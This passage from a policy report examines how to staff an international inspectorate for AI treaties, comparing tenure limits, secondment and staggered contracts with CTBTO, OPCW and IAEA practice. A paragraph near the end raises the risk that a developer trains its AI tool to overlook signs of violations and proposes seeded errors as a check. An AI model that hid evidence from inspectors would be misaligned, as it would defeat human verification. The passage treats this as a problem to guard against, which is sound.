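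A newer programme began in autumn 2023 with 77 trainees from 37 countries. CTBTO's *Surrogate Inspector Trainees Gain Valuable Insights with new OSI Training Programme* describes how they learn by acting out an inspection. A course leader plays an official of the inspected state, and the trainees negotiate access with that official. They also plan a search, take samples and hand them over in a way that preserves the evidence.

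Full rehearsals are rare. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment went to Namibia for one that ran from 10 October to 20 November. The teams practised a kind of inspection that nobody has yet carried out, searching about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) gives the cost as N$150 million, very roughly $9 million, or about $36,000 per expert.

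A roster suits infrequent inspections because the experts keep their technical skills current in their regular jobs and the organisation does not pay their salaries between inspections. However, a government can remove an expert by ending the nomination. Many of the best candidates for an AI roster would also work between inspections for the companies being inspected, so the interim body would have to draw mainly on universities, public laboratories and AI institutes. It could then use the roster for challenge inspections, but daily monitoring of data centres would need permanent staff.

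### A seven-year limit in a thirty-year-old body

The CTBTO's seven-year limit applies to its staff, not to the outside experts on its roster. The two big rehearsals before the one in Namibia took place in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Professional staff who worked on the one in Jordan would normally have had to leave by the end of 2021, so hardly any of them can have been in post for Namibia. An outside expert could have taken part in all three. In effect, the limit has left some of the commission's institutional memory with outside experts, whom governments can withdraw.

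The damage is smaller in the monitoring network, which runs every day and gives new staff real signals to learn from. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. An interim AI body could likewise start its staff on work that does not need a treaty in force, such as checking chip declarations that governments make voluntarily, so that they can learn while they wait.

The limit could also remove people just before they are needed. If the last of the 44 required states ratified the test ban tomorrow, the treaty would take effect in 180 days. A specialist with five months of tenure left would leave about a month before the first inspection became possible, after nearly seven years of preparing for it.

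### What AI proposals say about staff

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements focus more on methods than on the employment terms of the people who would apply them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes institutions in more detail than most. It contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would create a technical body with seven divisions, for tasks such as tracking chips, checking how developers use them and controlling research. The body's Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once. The article that creates the body gives no staff numbers or pay scale and sets no limit on how long other staff can serve.

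National officials would do much of the inspecting. A training run above a certain size could start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two governments would also place auditors in some high-risk organisations. For challenge inspections, both the accusing and the accused state would have to approve the team, and the technical body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors.

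This design reduces the need to hire engineers on an international salary, and each of the two powers would trust its own people. But other countries would depend on inspectors who answer to Washington or Beijing. Only members of the executive council would pay dues, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could cripple the technical body by not paying.

The draft's timetable makes early training essential. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, states would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities, with on-site inspections during the move. The first OPCW inspectors trained for 140 days. If AI inspectors needed as long and started on the day the agreement took effect, they would finish 20 days after the deadline.

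An early agreement may also need more inspectors than a later one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technical methods that are not ready yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that governments could use physical inspection now, but describes it as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. At the IAEA's ratio for Rokkasho of eight or nine people for every three on duty, keeping two inspectors on site all the time at each of 20 data centres would require 107 to 120 people.

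Some of the work calls for people who are not engineers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses formal whistleblower programmes and interviews with developers' employees, who might reveal a violation unintentionally, as ways to verify compliance. An inspectorate would need skilled interviewers who speak the employees' language and can protect sources.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a slower plan, which leaves trial audits and inspections of data centres to a fifth phase. It notes that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. A gradual start would give an interim body time to recruit, but the methods its first staff learned might be obsolete before they inspected anything.

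Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and accept that an agreement to halt the largest training runs could leave some experts unemployed. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A permanent inspectorate could hire some of those who lost their jobs, probably for much less than they earned before. The interim body would have to recruit earlier, while the companies were still paying full salaries.

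### Three ways to fill 100 technical posts

The next table compares three staffing models for a hypothetical inspectorate with 100 technical posts. The figures are calculated on the assumption that recruitment is steady, leavers are replaced immediately, everyone serves a full term, and newcomers have no inspection experience. In model C, core staff stay for 15 years and secondees for two.

| | A: seven-year terms | B: half on loan | C: mixed |
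|---|---|---|---|
| Core staff | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Staff on seven-year terms | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Secondees | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Leavers a year | 14 | 32 | 19 |
| Share with at least two years' service | 71% | 36% | 62% |
| Share with at least four years' service | 43% | 21% | 43% |
| Posts lost to a 20-week course each year | 5.5 | 12.4 | 7.4 |

In model C, about 19 staff would leave each year (30/15 + 50/7 + 20/2). About 26 of the core staff and 36 of those on seven-year terms would have served at least two years, but none of the secondees would have.

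The half-seconded model would be the quickest to set up, because governments can lend people who already have the skills and, in some cases, a security clearance. If governments paid the secondees, the inspectorate would also save about $6.6 million a year at P-4 rates, compared with $2.6 million under the mixed model. But it would spend an eighth of its working time on training newcomers, and the experienced minority would have to supervise nearly everyone else.

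Half the technical staff would also depend on a government for their next job, which is well over Hammarskjöld's limit of about a third. The mixed model stays below that limit, and its core staff have less reason to please a future employer than people on seven-year terms do.

The model with only seven-year terms is the most open to governments that want posts for their nationals, because it would offer about 14 vacancies a year to candidates from any member state. The mixed model would offer nine and the half-seconded model seven, because governments that could afford to lend specialists would fill the other vacancies. A common fund for secondees' salaries would let poorer countries lend people too.

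Secondment helps most by keeping the staff's knowledge current. At any time, 64 of the 100 specialists in the half-seconded model would have joined within the past two years, compared with 38 in the mixed model and 29 if everyone had a seven-year term.

Resignations would narrow the differences. If a quarter of the people on seven-year terms resigned each year while core staff and secondees stayed, the share of staff with two years' service would fall to 52% under both the seven-year and mixed models, and to 26% with half the staff on loan. The mixed model therefore depends on finding 30 people who will stay. They are more likely to be team leaders, data-centre engineers and experts in seals than machine-learning researchers.

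On balance, the mixed model suits a permanent inspectorate best. It gives up some experience at two years to gain fresher skills, matches the seven-year model at four years, and keeps a few people who remember the beginning. But an interim body cannot honestly promise anyone a 15-year post. It could start with up to half its specialists on loan and reduce that share as states ratify the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, it could offer core posts to the best of its own staff.

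### Avoiding a mass departure in year seven

Giving the first recruits contracts of different lengths would keep them from all leaving together. The next table assumes that the body fills all 100 posts in its first year, that nobody resigns and that every replacement gets a standard seven-year contract.

| Departures at the end of year | All on seven-year terms | Founding terms of three to seven years | Founding terms of three to nine years |
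|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 0 | 20 a year | 14 or 15 a year |
| 7 | 100 | 20 | 14 or 15 |
| 8 and 9 | 0 | 0 | 14 or 15 a year |
| 10 to 13 | 0 | 20 a year | 14 or 15 a year |
| 14 | 100 | 20 | 14 or 15 |

Initial terms of three to nine years work best because they give seven different lengths, one for each year of the standard seven-year term. The replacements for the three-year group leave in year ten, the year after the nine-year group, so one group continues to leave each year. After the departures in year seven, 71% of the staff would have at least two years' service, whereas with uniform terms all the staff would be new.

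The drawback is that about 29 of the founding staff would serve longer than seven years, which some governments would resist. If no one could serve more than seven years, terms of three to seven years would still keep the largest group of departures to 20 people.

Matching contract length to the job makes sense, with three or four years for people whose skills date quickly and eight or nine for team leaders. But if most machine-learning engineers were American or Chinese, their governments might complain that their nationals got the worst terms. The body could instead draw lots for contract length within each profession before making any offers, so that candidates knew when their contracts would end before they accepted.

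Staggering matters less for specialists who resign often, since few of them would still be there in year seven.

### Work for AI tools and skills that date

An inspectorate could use AI tools for much of its work with records. They could compare chips' serial numbers with sales data, search satellite images for undeclared data centres, and translate and summarise documents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to report all the code and data for larger training runs in advance, and inspectors would check that the code used only approved techniques. Tools could read the code first and mark doubtful passages for an engineer. A person can check a sample of the results in each of these tasks.

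Inspectors would still have to negotiate access, examine seals and interview employees. They would also have to sign the findings, because a government accused of cheating would want to question somebody about the evidence.

The best tools come from the companies the inspectorate would inspect. A developer might see confidential records if its model ran on its own computers, but the inspectorate could avoid this by running downloadable models on the inspectorate's machines. A developer could also train its model to overlook certain signs. To guard against this, the inspectorate could use tools from two unconnected developers and plant known errors in the records to see whether both tools found them, much as the OPCW sends control samples to laboratories.

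Some skills would be out of date within a few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations when an inspector joined could be trained with fewer than 10²² a little over four years later. The draft would restrict research partly to slow this decline, but inspectors would still have to keep relearning which training runs deserved attention.

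Knowledge of particular chips, training methods and ways to draw out a model's abilities would probably go out of date fastest, so two-year secondments are a good way to supply it. The ability to count equipment, protect evidence, question a witness or judge whether a building's power supply fits its declared use should last much longer, and it suits core staff. People on seven-year terms fall in between. The inspectorate could send them to a public laboratory for a few months halfway through their terms, which would avoid the conflict of interest that a placement at an AI company would create.

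### Clauses for the founding resolution

The hardest clause is the one that sets when a person's service starts to count towards the limit. If it counts from the day the treaty takes effect, staff of a body that waits thirty years for that day have no limit in the meantime. If it counts from each person's first day, someone who joins four years before the treaty takes effect has only three years left for real inspections. Guaranteeing everyone at least three more years would create a new wave of departures, because everyone due to leave during those three years, about 43 out of 100 staff, would leave at the end of the third. It would be better to add two years to every contract on the day the treaty takes effect. Nobody would then have to leave during the first two years of inspections, and departures would afterwards resume in the same order.

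| Matter to settle | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Second stage of hiring | Begins at a set number of ratifications, with candidates and contracts ready |
| Founding contracts | Three to nine years, with the last day in the letter of appointment |
| Service clock | Runs from the first day of work; every contract gains two years when the treaty takes effect |
| Move to the permanent body | Automatic, on the same terms |
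| Citizens of states that have signed but not ratified | May stay for a fixed period, such as three years |
| Failure of the treaty | Six months' pay from a reserve |
| Dues | Compulsory from signature; a state a year in arrears loses its vote |
| Secondees | Up to half of technical posts at first and a fifth after the treaty takes effect; pay comes from a common fund |
| On-call experts | Governments nominate them but cannot withdraw them once an inspection has begun |
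| Pay, shares and later jobs | An allowance for scarce skills, and cooling-off rules that recruits accept before joining |

The rule on dues follows that of the test ban commission, where a signatory normally loses its vote if it has not paid within 365 days of receiving the bill, according to the CTBTO. Losing a vote matters less to a large payer that can get its way without voting, so the reserve would still be necessary.

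Governments would also need to agree on who leads. At its first session, the OPCW Preparatory Commission agreed that if its own head came from a developed country, the OPCW's first Director-General should come from a developing one. The Commission appointed Ian Kenyon, a Briton, and José Bustani, a Brazilian, became the OPCW's first Director-General. An AI agreement might need a similar bargain between the United States and China, or a rule that the first two heads come from neither country.

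The chemical weapons commission took every decision by consensus, so a single government could block a staff rule, and the commission closed without agreeing on a tenure limit. An interim AI body could instead decide staffing questions by a two-thirds majority. Governments could also write the main staffing rules into the resolution that creates the body, before it has any staff who could lose their jobs under those rules.
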